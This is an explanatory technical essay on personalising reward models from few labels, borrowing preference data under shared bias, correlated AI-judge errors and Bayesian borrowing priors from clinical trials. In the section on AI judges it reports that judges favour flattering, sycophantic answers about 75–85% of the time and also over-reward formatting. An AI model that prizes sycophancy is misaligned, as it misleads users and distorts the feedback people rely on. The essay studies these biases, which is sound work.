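Suppose one component measures detail and another brevity. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for brevity, and answer B scores 1 and 3. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 1.6 and B 1.4, and so prefers A. A user who weights both components at 0.5 prefers B, by 2.0 to 1.0. Nobody has to name the components, and users do not have to explain their taste, because training finds the scores that best account for the differences between people.

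The shared components are learned from other raters' data. A few labels from a new user could never train a network with billions of parameters, but they may be enough to choose a handful of weights on those components. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the components have to come from data with rater identities. The Google DeepMind team simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten labels from a new user, their method predicted about 70% of that user's choices. Refitting the final layer of an ordinary reward model on the same ten labels did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The ordinary model was trained on pooled labels, so its training probably did little to preserve features on which people disagree.

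### How many raters the components need

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a model's error on new people can exceed its error on the training data. With R raters who each supply q comparisons, the main part of the bound is proportional to

√((W/q + B)/R),

where W is the variance of the loss within a rater and B is the variance of the average loss between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term. If W is four times B, raising q from 10 to 1,000 lowers this part of the bound by 15%, while doubling the number of raters lowers it by 29%. Estimates of the general mean μ depend on the number of groups for the same reason.

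For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest with one comparison per rater, but a developer should still collect more than one from each. The bound describes how well the training error predicts the error on new people, not how well the components can be learned from the data. A single comparison from each person cannot show that the people who like brevity also dislike formatting, or distinguish a stable taste from a random choice. It makes sense to recruit more raters once each rater has given enough labels to show a pattern.

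### Results with a few labels per user

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on human data in *LoRe*. They added components to an existing reward model, learned them from 643 PRISM participants, and then fitted weights on those components for another 643. They chose the number of components by cross-validation and required each user's weights to be positive and sum to one. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of prototypes, each with an ideal answer or a typical response to a prompt. The reward is higher the closer an answer is to the user's mixture. The table shows accuracy at predicting new users' choices.

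| Method | New users | Labels per new user | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | PRISM participants | 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| LoRe | Crowdworkers comparing summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | Simulated, from ten reward models | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PAL | Simulated, preferring long or short summaries | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |

The ten-point PRISM gain is large for four labels. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *FSPO*, for a similar setting, that N yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, which is 16 here. Such a gain is therefore possible only if the participants' differences follow a few strong patterns. The experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on four labels in practice.

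The small gain for the crowdworkers fits credibility theory, because these workers differ little from one another. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the five most active workers in that dataset each agreed with the majority vote on 81% to 87% of comparisons.

PAL's result comes from a much easier problem. The experimenters replaced the workers' real choices with a rule based on length, so there were only two kinds of user, and a single comparison could in principle tell them apart. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues measured PAL at 59.0% for new users, slightly below the shared model, but they used PAL's published settings, which may not have suited the new data.

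Shenfeld and colleagues tested their version, PReF, on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set the weights, then judged 15 pairs of answers. Each pair contained an answer from GPT-4o and a version of that answer adapted to the learned weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. The components came from simulated users, so this is good evidence that components can transfer to people. But the volunteers did not judge any answers improved using a single reward for all users, so some of the advantage may have come from changes that nearly everyone would like.

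Choosing the questions well also saves labels. PReF selects the pair of answers for the user to compare where the current uncertainty about the user's weights matters most. In a test with simulated labels, 15 such questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

### Where shrinkage enters

With four labels and a dozen components, many different weights fit the labels perfectly, so something else has to decide between them. The credibility approach would estimate the mean w̄ and covariance matrix T of the weights across existing users, then choose a new user's weights by minimising

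(sum of the user's losses) + ½(w − w̄)ᵀT⁻¹(w − w̄).

The penalty is weak for components where people differ a lot and strong for those where they agree. A user without labels would get the average weights.

None of the three 2025 methods with results above does exactly this. PReF's penalty pulls all weights toward zero with equal strength, so it would predict that a user without labels is indifferent between all answers, even where almost everyone prefers the same one. LoRe has no penalty, but it requires positive weights that sum to one, which keeps every user within the range of the components. PAL uses the same restriction. Using w̄ as the target would probably help most in the first few comparisons, before a user's own labels can establish the preferences that nearly everyone shares.

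A 2026 successor, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), comes closer. It learns starting weights from existing users, then adjusts them by gradient descent on a new user's comparisons. Like other fine-tuning, this shrinks the result toward the starting weights. MRM trains the starting weights to work well after adjustment, so they need not equal the average of the users' final weights.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, suspect that a small set of shared components is too restrictive. Their method, called test-time training, changes weights inside the network instead. For each of the user's past comparisons, it takes the network's internal representation of the chosen answer, k⁺, and of the rejected one, k⁻. In a simplified network with one such layer, the reward of a new answer with representation k then changes by an amount proportional to

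Σ(k⁺ − k⁻)·k.

An answer's score rises if it resembles answers the user chose and falls if it resembles answers the user rejected. The network makes this adjustment in only one forward pass, and the developer trains the shared parameters with the adjustment applied.

The formula sums over a user's comparisons, so the personal correction keeps growing as they accumulate, whereas a credibility weight would level off near 1. Training can set a suitable scale for histories of typical length, but the correction may be too small for a user with two comparisons and too large for one with 200. A developer could check this by measuring accuracy separately for short and long histories.

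Wang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated users, with a reward model of only half a billion parameters.

| Method | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user | Mixtures of reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Putting past comparisons in the prompt helped surprisingly little. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the prompt, only 14% of the model's correct predictions changed, compared with 78% for test-time training. The predictions evidently depended on the content of the past answers but mostly not on which ones the user had preferred.

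Larger models with suitable training may learn more from a user's examples in the prompt. Singh and colleagues trained a language model on more than a million synthetic preferences to infer a user's taste from a few examples, and real users preferred its answers to unpersonalised ones 70% of the time. The ranking of methods also changes between studies. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a small separate network to predict from a user's examples, barely improved on a shared model in the tests by Wang and colleagues. In the study by Dong and colleagues, GPO used only 30 to 300 comparisons and performed almost as well as separate models trained on each user's full data. The two studies used different base models and simulated users differently. A developer should therefore run a small test of the methods on the intended users before choosing one.

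### Users outside the learned components

Under the credibility formula, a target's own labels eventually outweigh the borrowed data, but they cannot do so when the reward components are fixed. If a user cares about something that no component measures, more labels only help the developer find the best mixture of the available components. The gap between that mixture and the user's preferences acts like a systematic bias b.

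Suppose the squared error from having few labels is 0.6/n for a model that fits only a few weights on shared components, and 60/n for a separate model of the user, where n is the number of labels from that user. If the components miss the user's taste by a squared gap of 0.05, the shared-component model still has lower total error until the user has supplied about 1,200 labels. With a gap of 0.5, that advantage ends at about 120 labels. Imperfect components are therefore better than a separate model for most users, but users with the most unusual preferences lose the most from them.

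Requiring positive weights makes the problem worse. If every component rewards thorough answers to some extent, no positive mixture of them can represent someone who dislikes thoroughness. Reward features and PReF allow negative weights, so they can represent that person if thoroughness varies separately from the other components.

Dong and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence, though they tested other methods. They used eight reward models as simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate model for the user preserved them. A personalised model, which combined one network for everyone with a learned code for each user, captured them only partly. Yet the personalised model had the best average accuracy across users, by up to 6% over separate models, so a developer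 who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. Lending new users the model of the most similar existing user was only marginally better than using the shared model.

These users had plenty of data. A separate model is not realistic for someone with 20 labels, and the developer needs a way to let the person's own labels gradually override the components. One way, suggested by credibility theory, is to replace the general mean μ with the prediction from the components, and τ² with the variance of users around that prediction. In the earlier example of concise answers, the standard deviation between groups was 10 percentage points and K was 23. If the components explain three quarters of that variance, the remaining standard deviation is 5 points and K rises to 92.

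With ten labels, a typical user's error then falls from 8.3 points to 4.7, assuming the developer already knows the user's component weights. For an unusual user whose true rate is 20 points away from the prediction, the error would stay at 20 points with the components alone. With direct labels as well, the average error is still 18 points after ten labels, but it falls to 10 points after 92 and 2 points after 920.

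## When the borrowed data is wrong in the same direction

The credibility formula works when targets differ from the general mean in unpredictable directions, because those differences average to zero. It can fail badly when the borrowed sources all differ from the target in the same direction. The simplest case is a single borrowed source with a fixed bias.

### The best weight for a biased source

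A borrowed source with bias b is never worth more than σ²/b² direct labels, however large it is, as the calculation of loss weights showed. With unlimited borrowed data, the best weight on the direct labels is therefore

w = n / (n + σ²/b²).

This is the credibility weight with b² in place of τ². The squared error at this weight is σ²/(n + σ²/b²), the same as n + σ²/b² direct labels would achieve without borrowing. The table shows the ceiling σ²/b² for σ² = 0.24 and how much the best mixture reduces the squared error compared with direct labels alone.

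| Bias (b) | Ceiling, in direct labels | Reduction with 10 direct labels | With 50 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96 | 91% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.10 | 24 | 71% | 32% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 6 | 38% | 11% | 3% |

Halving the bias of a borrowed source makes it worth four times as many direct labels. A developer who already has a large borrowed dataset therefore gains more from finding a less biased source than from adding more data from the same one.

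At the best weight, the mixture always beats the direct labels alone, even if the bias is very large. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) proves this for companies that use old experiments to improve the estimate from a new one. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows the bias b, and anyone who knew both its size and its direction could subtract it. The formula is more useful for judging how much a source with a suspected bias could help.

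### How agreement hides a shared bias

The credibility formula does not need b for any one target, because it uses τ², the average squared gap between targets and the general mean. Suppose, however, that the borrowed sources are centred on a value that differs by β from the mean of the targets they are meant to represent. A target's gap from the sources' mean is then β plus a random part with variance τ², and the average squared gap is

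τ² + β².

The right credibility constant is therefore σ²/(τ² + β²), but the spread among the sources can only be used to estimate τ². The subtraction formula starts from Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², and adding β to every source's rate yᵢ also adds β to their mean ȳ, so β cancels. Collecting more sources, or more labels from each, would not help estimate β.

Suppose several sources choose the concise answer 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points between them, while the target's true rate is 75%. Then K = 0.24/0.0004 = 600, so 50 direct labels get a weight Z of 50/650, or 0.08. The combined estimate averages 61%, with a squared error of 0.0192. The direct labels alone would have a squared error of 0.75 × 0.25/50 = 0.00375, about a fifth as much. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

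| Direct labels (n) | Weight (Z) | Average estimate | Error, credibility estimate | Error, direct labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 60% | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 61% | 13.9 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 64% | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| 600 | 0.50 | 68% | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,200 | 0.67 | 70% | 5.1 | 1.3 |

With ten labels, the two methods are almost equally bad. More labels then make the credibility estimate less accurate relative to the direct average, because the average improves much faster than Z rises. At around 600 labels, the credibility estimate has 18 times the squared error of the direct average, and its bias doesn't fall to 5 points until 1,200 labels. The formula gives the borrowed data the weight of 600 direct labels, although with a bias of 0.15 it is worth about eight.

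Treating the target as one more group when estimating τ² helps only if there are few sources, because the target looks more like a rare exception as more sources agree with one another. With five sources that agree this closely, the target's outlying rate raises the weight on its 50 labels from 0.08 to about 0.46, still below the best weight of 0.86. The weight is about 0.23 with 20 sources and about 0.11 with 100.

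Earlier targets are a better guide, because the average squared gap between them and the same sources includes β², even after subtracting sampling error. This works only if the new target resembles the earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues also worked out what happens as the number of sources grows without limit. They separate the sources' average bias, e, from the variance of their individual biases, δ. If a method weights the sources only by their precision, δ disappears from the final error but e remains. A more flexible method gives each source its own weight, depending on how far that source seems to be from the direct average. Its squared error approaches

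(v/(δ + v))² e² + (δ/(δ + v))² V,

where v is the sampling variance of the sources and V is the variance of the direct average used to set the weights. If the sources nearly agree, δ is small and the error stays close to e², because there is little variation that could cancel the shared bias. If they differ widely, the weights can cancel it, but they also fit the noise in the direct labels. Some disagreement among sources is therefore useful, whereas the credibility formula treats disagreement only as a reason to borrow less.

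### What a few direct labels can detect

A developer could try to estimate the bias from the data and put the result into the formula. With a large borrowed pool, the natural estimate of b² is

(X̄ − Ȳ)² − σ²/n.

Here X̄ is the average of the direct labels and Ȳ is the average of the borrowed ones. The estimate is correct on average, but it is computed from a single squared difference. In the example, the true b² is 0.0225, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.019 with 50 direct labels and 0.049 with ten. With ten labels, the estimate is negative almost half the time, as if there were no bias.

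Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, explain why this is hard to avoid. When the two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the target's rate from direct labels alone. A developer with too few labels to estimate that rate therefore can't reliably estimate the bias either.

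A significance test has the same difficulty. If the developer tests whether the target's rate differs from the sources' 60%, allowing a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each direction, then with ten labels the test detects a higher rate only if the target picks the concise answer all ten times. With 50 labels, the target must pick it at least 38 times. The table shows the test's power, the probability that it detects a real gap, for targets with rates above 60%.

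| True gap | 10 labels | 50 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2% | 7% | 30% |
| 10 points | 3% | 22% | 84% |
| 15 points | 6% | 51% | over 99% |
| 20 points | 11% | 81% | over 99% |

For the 75% target, 50 labels give the developer about an even chance of noticing a bias that multiplies the squared error by five.

Borrowing starts to do harm before the bias is easy to detect. At the credibility weight, the mixture beats direct labels alone only if

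b² < σ²/n + 2τ².

When the sources agree closely, τ² is small, and borrowing does net harm once the gap exceeds about one standard error of the direct average. But a test at the 5% level has only an even chance of detecting a gap of about two standard errors. If the sources' standard deviation is 2 points, borrowing does net harm when the gap exceeds about 7.5 points with 50 labels, or about 4.5 points with 200. More labels let the test detect smaller gaps, but they also make smaller gaps harmful.

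Oberst and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated several methods that estimate the bias and adjust the weight to it. Most did worst at moderate biases, which were large enough to add error but hard to detect. For a single quantity, no method can beat the direct estimate at every possible bias, because the borrowed value could be an arbitrary constant that carries no information about that quantity.

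James and Stein showed that estimating several quantities at once avoids this result, but only for the total error. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) uses this approach to combine a randomised experiment with a highly biased observational study, and its estimators beat the experiment alone in every condition tested.

### Negative transfer

Machine learning researchers use the term "negative transfer" when adding borrowed data makes performance on the target worse than leaving it out. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources*, give a Bayesian definition. They measure what a learner gains from the source data by the average of

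log(p(true value | source data) / p(true value)),

where p is the learner's probability or density for the true value. Transfer is negative if the average is zero or less. They trace the problem to wrong prior beliefs about the features specific to the source tasks, and their bound on the gain falls as the learner's model of the source data gets further from the truth.

In the example, the developer wrongly believes that the sources have no shared bias. Suppose the developer starts with a flat prior for the target's rate. After using the sources, the developer has a normal prior centred on 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. This lowers the density at the true rate of 75% by a factor of about 80 billion. It takes so many direct labels to move the estimate because they have to overcome this prior.

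The possible gain from mixing is much smaller than this kind of loss. Let A = σ²/n be the squared error of the direct labels and B = b² that of an unlimited borrowed source. The best mixture has a squared error of AB/(A + B), which is never less than half the smaller of A and B. For the 75% target with 50 direct labels, the best mixture reduces the better source's squared error by only 14%, while the credibility estimate multiplies it by five.

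Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, prove a more general result. If the loss and the set of available models are both convex, as in linear regression, combining the two datasets cannot make the best achievable error fall faster with more data than it would with the better dataset alone. A reward model that adds up fixed features with learned weights meets this condition. Combining the datasets can still reduce the error by a constant factor, such as the factor of two above.

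Larger gains are possible when the borrowed data fits two explanations equally well and only one holds for the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of a classifier that recognises objects by the colour of the background. A few target examples can rule out the background explanation, and the large borrowed dataset can then refine the one that remains. For a reward model, the two explanations might be correctness and length. If the correct answers in the borrowed comparisons are usually longer, some direct labels on pairs where the shorter answer is correct would separate the two. Neural reward models are not convex, so they could in principle benefit this way.

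The same work shows that training on both datasets together can do worse than training on the better one alone. Training a model on each dataset and using held-out target data to choose between them can also do worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a validation set will prevent negative transfer.

### Errors that AI judges share

Shared bias matters most in practice when a developer uses several AI judges and treats their agreement as confirmation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt formats each. They compared the judges' choices with trusted labels on 1,133 pairs of answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges. The number of independent judges that would give the same precision is

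k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges were therefore worth about 3.5. In up to 28% of their simulated comparisons between two systems, counting every vote separately produced a significant difference that disappeared once the test allowed for shared errors.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using different providers made little difference. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although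 a majority vote of just GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was still slightly more accurate.

As k grows, the formula approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, because extra judges do not reduce the error they share. The ceiling σ²/b² exists for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth 2.2 independent judges, and put the ceiling at about 2.6. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another and were scored against the majority of 100 human labels per item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges, each as accurate as these, would almost never have been wrong together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise finds that mixing model families does not make the errors independent when the judges share a prompt.

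These correlations show that judges fail on the same comparisons, but not that their errors favour the same kind of answer. Shared errors produce a bias b only when they favour one kind of answer more than another. If half of them favour longer answers and half favour shorter ones, they cancel in an estimate of how much the target values length.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured whether five judges favored or disfavored formatting and length. Some pairs had the same content with and without markdown formatting. In others, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Each score below is the share of choices for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the alternative.

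| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Mean | +0.53 | +0.18 |
| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The judges differ about as much on formatting as on length, so a developer who looked only at the spread would estimate a similar τ² for both. But the average preference for formatting is almost three times as large. Averaging the judges partly cancels their preferences on length but leaves a strong preference for formatting that people may not share. Two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. That gap is large, though the human sample is tiny and newer judges may behave differently.

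AI judges also share a bias toward flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they favoured sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The direction of a length bias is harder to predict. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that human annotators in several preference datasets tend to pick the longer answer, so borrowing human preference data does not remove the problem. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that several recent reward models penalise length and even prefer short wrong answers to long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. Correcting these models for the usual bias toward length would make them worse.

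### Sources with a common origin

Sources can also share a bias because they come from the same data or the same model. The four reward models tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were all trained on one version of the Skywork preference collection, which was also used to train many other leading open reward models. If that collection doesn't reflect a target's preferences, all four models will probably err in the same direction, so their agreement adds little evidence.

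Training two reward models on different preference data may not be enough to make them independent. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-word answer. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about personal achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. On average, the ten best-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about achievement. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement.

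The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the original language models. When they trained new reward models on different datasets and amounts of data, the inherited difference was surprisingly durable. If a developer combines five Llama-based reward models, all five may therefore share the same bias.

Choosing judges from different model families doesn't reliably prevent shared errors either. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but considerably more on another. Comparing the sources with direct labels is a better check than relying on model family, provided there are enough labels to detect a difference.

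### Moving a reward model between datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how well a reward model trained on one preference dataset predicts the preferences in another. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small language model on the real labels in half of a dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on real labels. They tested each model on held-out comparisons from its own dataset and on the other datasets in the same category, whose labels it had not seen.

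This design separates the accuracy lost to imperfect labels from the accuracy lost to borrowing from the wrong population. On average, a model trained on another dataset's real labels was 5.2 points less accurate than one trained on the test dataset's own labels. Replacing the real labels with the small model's labels lowered accuracy by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the training method. For these datasets, the choice of source affected accuracy more than the quality of its labels did.

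The table shows the percentage of comparisons the larger models predicted correctly after training on real labels from another helpfulness dataset. The figures in brackets are for models trained on the test dataset itself.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 61.0 (72.6) | 58.4 (71.3) |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 73.5 (77.3) | 71.9 (77.4) |
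| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 67.8 (79.3) | 65.4 (79.2) |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 71.5 (77.3) | 75.2 (77.4) |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 71.3 (79.3) | 69.7 (79.2) |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 64.7 (72.6) | 63.0 (71.3) |

Every transferred model beat the 50% expected from guessing, so borrowing would have helped in every case if the target had no labels. Some transfers came close to direct training. For example, Qwen lost only 2.2 points when transferred from Anthropic Helpful to UltraFeedback. The average loss in the table is about 8 points, which implies an average of only about 2 points for the harmlessness datasets. But Qwen lost almost 13 points between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, although both are supposed to measure helpfulness.

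For that pair, learning the source more accurately may have hurt. In one method, the larger model writes reasons and the smaller one uses them to choose a label. Qwen trained on these labels predicted HelpSteer3 much less accurately (64% instead of 79%) but Anthropic Helpful more accurately (68% instead of 58%). Llama showed a smaller effect in the same direction. A shared bias would produce this pattern, since cleaner labels from a biased source reproduce its bias more exactly. But across all the pairs, the method transferred worse than the others, so this result is not a general reason to prefer noisy labels.

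The accuracy losses also don't measure b directly, because the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as in their annotators' preferences. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (word fragments) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, so a model trained on the first has seen few answers like those in the second. None of the models was trained on both borrowed data and direct labels from the test dataset, so the study does not show how many direct labels would make borrowing harmful.

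The datasets contain a close match to the example of sources that agree on 60%. The preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful and 56% in both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. The standard deviation between these three rates is under 2 points, which gives a K of about 800. In RAIL, one of the harmlessness datasets, the rate is 34%. A developer who borrowed from the three helpfulness datasets and had 50 labels from RAIL would estimate RAIL's rate at about 56%. The developer would at least know that harmlessness is a different task. If the target were a new group of users asking for help, the developer could not tell from the three agreeing datasets that the group's preferences were different.

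## Rules that reduce borrowing when the two sources disagree

A developer with 50 direct labels can at least compare them with the borrowed data and borrow less if the two disagree. Statisticians have developed many rules for this, mostly for clinical trials, where a new trial has few control patients and older trials have many. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) counts 218 methods for borrowing between patient populations. In 164 of them, the amount borrowed depends on how well the two datasets agree.

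The following example compares four well-known rules. In the borrowed data, the concise answer was chosen in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and the target has given 50 direct labels. Suppose the target picked the concise answer 32, 36 or 45 times, which puts its rate 4, 12 or 30 percentage points above the borrowed 60%. The calculations treat both averages as normally distributed, with a variance of σ² = 0.24 per label, so the direct average has a standard error of 6.9 points.

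### Testing before pooling

The simplest rule, test-then-pool, runs a significance test on the gap between the direct average X̄ and the borrowed average Ȳ. If

|X̄ − Ȳ| > 1.96 × √(σ²/n + σ²/m),

the developer discards the borrowed data. Otherwise the developer pools all the labels as if they came from one source. The significance level sets the discount, which can only be all or nothing.

In the example the threshold is 13.9 points. A target with 36 concise choices passes the test, and pooling gives an estimate of 61%. With 37, the gap just exceeds the threshold and the estimate jumps to 74%. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) criticises both outcomes of the test. A small trial may lack the power to detect a bias, so the analyst pools data that should stay separate, and a rejection discards everything the borrowed data could have contributed.

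With several sources, the developer can test each one separately and pool only those that pass. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes this version. Separate testing removes a source that differs from the rest, but it does little about a bias that all the sources share, because they will tend to pass or fail together.

Another version, proposed in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (Yang, Liu and Evans, 2026), pools the two sources only if the data show that the difference between them is acceptably small. This guards against treating a failure to detect a difference as evidence of agreement, but it needs many direct labels. To show at the usual 5% level that a gap is below 5 points, a developer with these 1,000 borrowed labels would need about 350 direct ones, even if the two observed rates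 were identical. With that many, the direct average has a standard error of only 2.6 points, so there is much less reason to borrow.

### Discounts built into the prior

The other three rules turn the borrowed data into a Bayesian prior for the target's rate θ and weaken that prior. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, raises the likelihood L of the borrowed data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

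prior(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) × L(θ | borrowed data)^a₀.

Here π₀ is a vague starting prior. Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplier, which gives the earlier weighted loss, with a₀ as the weight on each borrowed example. Alt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *hdbayes*, note that the prior counts as a₀ × m observations. Setting a₀ to 0.05 gives the 1,000 borrowed labels the weight of 50 direct ones, and the estimate is always halfway between the two averages. A fixed a₀ stays the same however much the sources disagree, so the borrowed data's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to the gap.

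To make the discount react, an analyst can give a₀ a prior of its own and learn it from the data. Let B be the share of the weight that goes to the borrowed data, a₀m/(n + a₀m), and let x be the observed gap in standard errors of the direct average. The likelihood of a given a₀ is then proportional to

√B × e^(−Bx²/2).

This is highest at B = 1/x² if the gap exceeds one standard error, and at full borrowing otherwise. For the 12-point gap, x is 1.73 and the best-supported borrowed weight is one third. But under a uniform prior on a₀, the average weight is 83%. The uniform prior favors heavy borrowing because it gives only a 5% chance that 1,000 borrowed labels are worth fewer than 50 direct ones. With 100,000 borrowed labels, that chance would be 0.05%.

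In *From priors to performance*, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe another difficulty. When a₀ is uncertain, the formula needs a normalising constant for every value of a₀, and each constant is an integral over all the model's parameters. Software can estimate these integrals for a regression with a few coefficients, but estimating them is hardly practical for a neural network.

The commensurate prior, due to Hobbs and colleagues, centres the target's value on the source's value θ₀:

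θ ~ Normal(θ₀, 1/p).

The precision p replaces 1/τ² in the credibility formula. The analyst gives p a prior with a narrow peak at a high value, where borrowing is heavy, and a broad part at low values, where there is little borrowing. The data then shift probability between the two parts. Chen and colleagues put the peak near 200 and spread the rest roughly evenly between 0 and 3. If these defaults apply to log-odds, they correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points at the peak and at least 14 points elsewhere. Neither part fits well when gaps are typically 5 to 10 points.

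An advantage of the commensurate prior is that each coefficient in a regression has its own p. In the earlier example of a borrowed pool that was accurate on correctness but biased toward length, the ideal direct weights were 0.06 for correctness and 0.90 for length. If the observed gaps equalled the true biases and half the prior probability lay on the peak, this rule would give weights of 0.27 and 0.86. It would borrow too little on correctness, but it would weight the two features differently without anyone having to specify which one is biased.

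The robust mixture prior adds a second, much vaguer prior to the one from the borrowed data:

prior(θ) = w × π_source(θ) + (1 − w) × π_vague(θ).

Weber, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, interpret the weight on the vague part as the prior probability that the source is irrelevant to the target. After the direct labels arrive, w becomes

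w* = w × f_source / (w × f_source + (1 − w) × f_vague),

where each f is the probability density that one part of the prior had assigned to the observed direct average. As the gap grows, f_source falls much faster than f_vague, so the analysis drops the source.

The vague part must not be too wide. With w = 0.5 and a vague part worth one label, a gap of 12 points leaves a 63% probability that the source is relevant. Making the vague part ten times as wide raises this to 94%, because a very wide prior assigns little density to the observed result. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* that there are standard choices of this part for rates, such as a uniform prior, but no accepted default for normally distributed outcomes. Like those outcomes, a reward model's score gaps have no upper limit, so a developer applying the rule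 to them would also have to choose a width.

The table shows the estimates from all four rules, including both forms of the power prior. The commensurate and mixture priors each start with equal probabilities on their two parts.

| Rule | Target observed at 64% | At 72% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-then-pool | 60% | 61% | 90% |
| Power prior, a₀ = 0.05 | 62% | 66% | 75% |
| Power prior, a₀ learned | 61% | 62% | 82% |
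| Commensurate prior | 61% | 66% | 87% |
| Robust mixture prior | 61% | 65% | 89% |

The rules give nearly the same estimate when the gap is small. When it is large, only the fixed power prior still moves the estimate halfway toward the borrowed data. The 12-point gap is the hard case because it could easily be either chance or a real difference, and the estimates for it range from 61% to 66%.

Clinical trials have used such priors with very few direct observations. Weber and colleagues describe a test of the drug secukinumab for a form of spinal arthritis. The researchers condensed data from 533 control patients in eight earlier trials into a prior equivalent to 43 patients. They then needed only six new control patients, compared with 24 who received the drug. The discount was large because response rates in the earlier trials ranged from 12% to 37%.

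### The cost of a moderate gap

A rule should be judged by its error over many possible samples, since the developer sees only one. For test-then-pool with a very large borrowed pool, Zhang and colleagues derive the mean squared error at any true bias b. With V = σ²/n, it is approximately

b²q + V × [1 − q + u·φ(u) − l·φ(l)],

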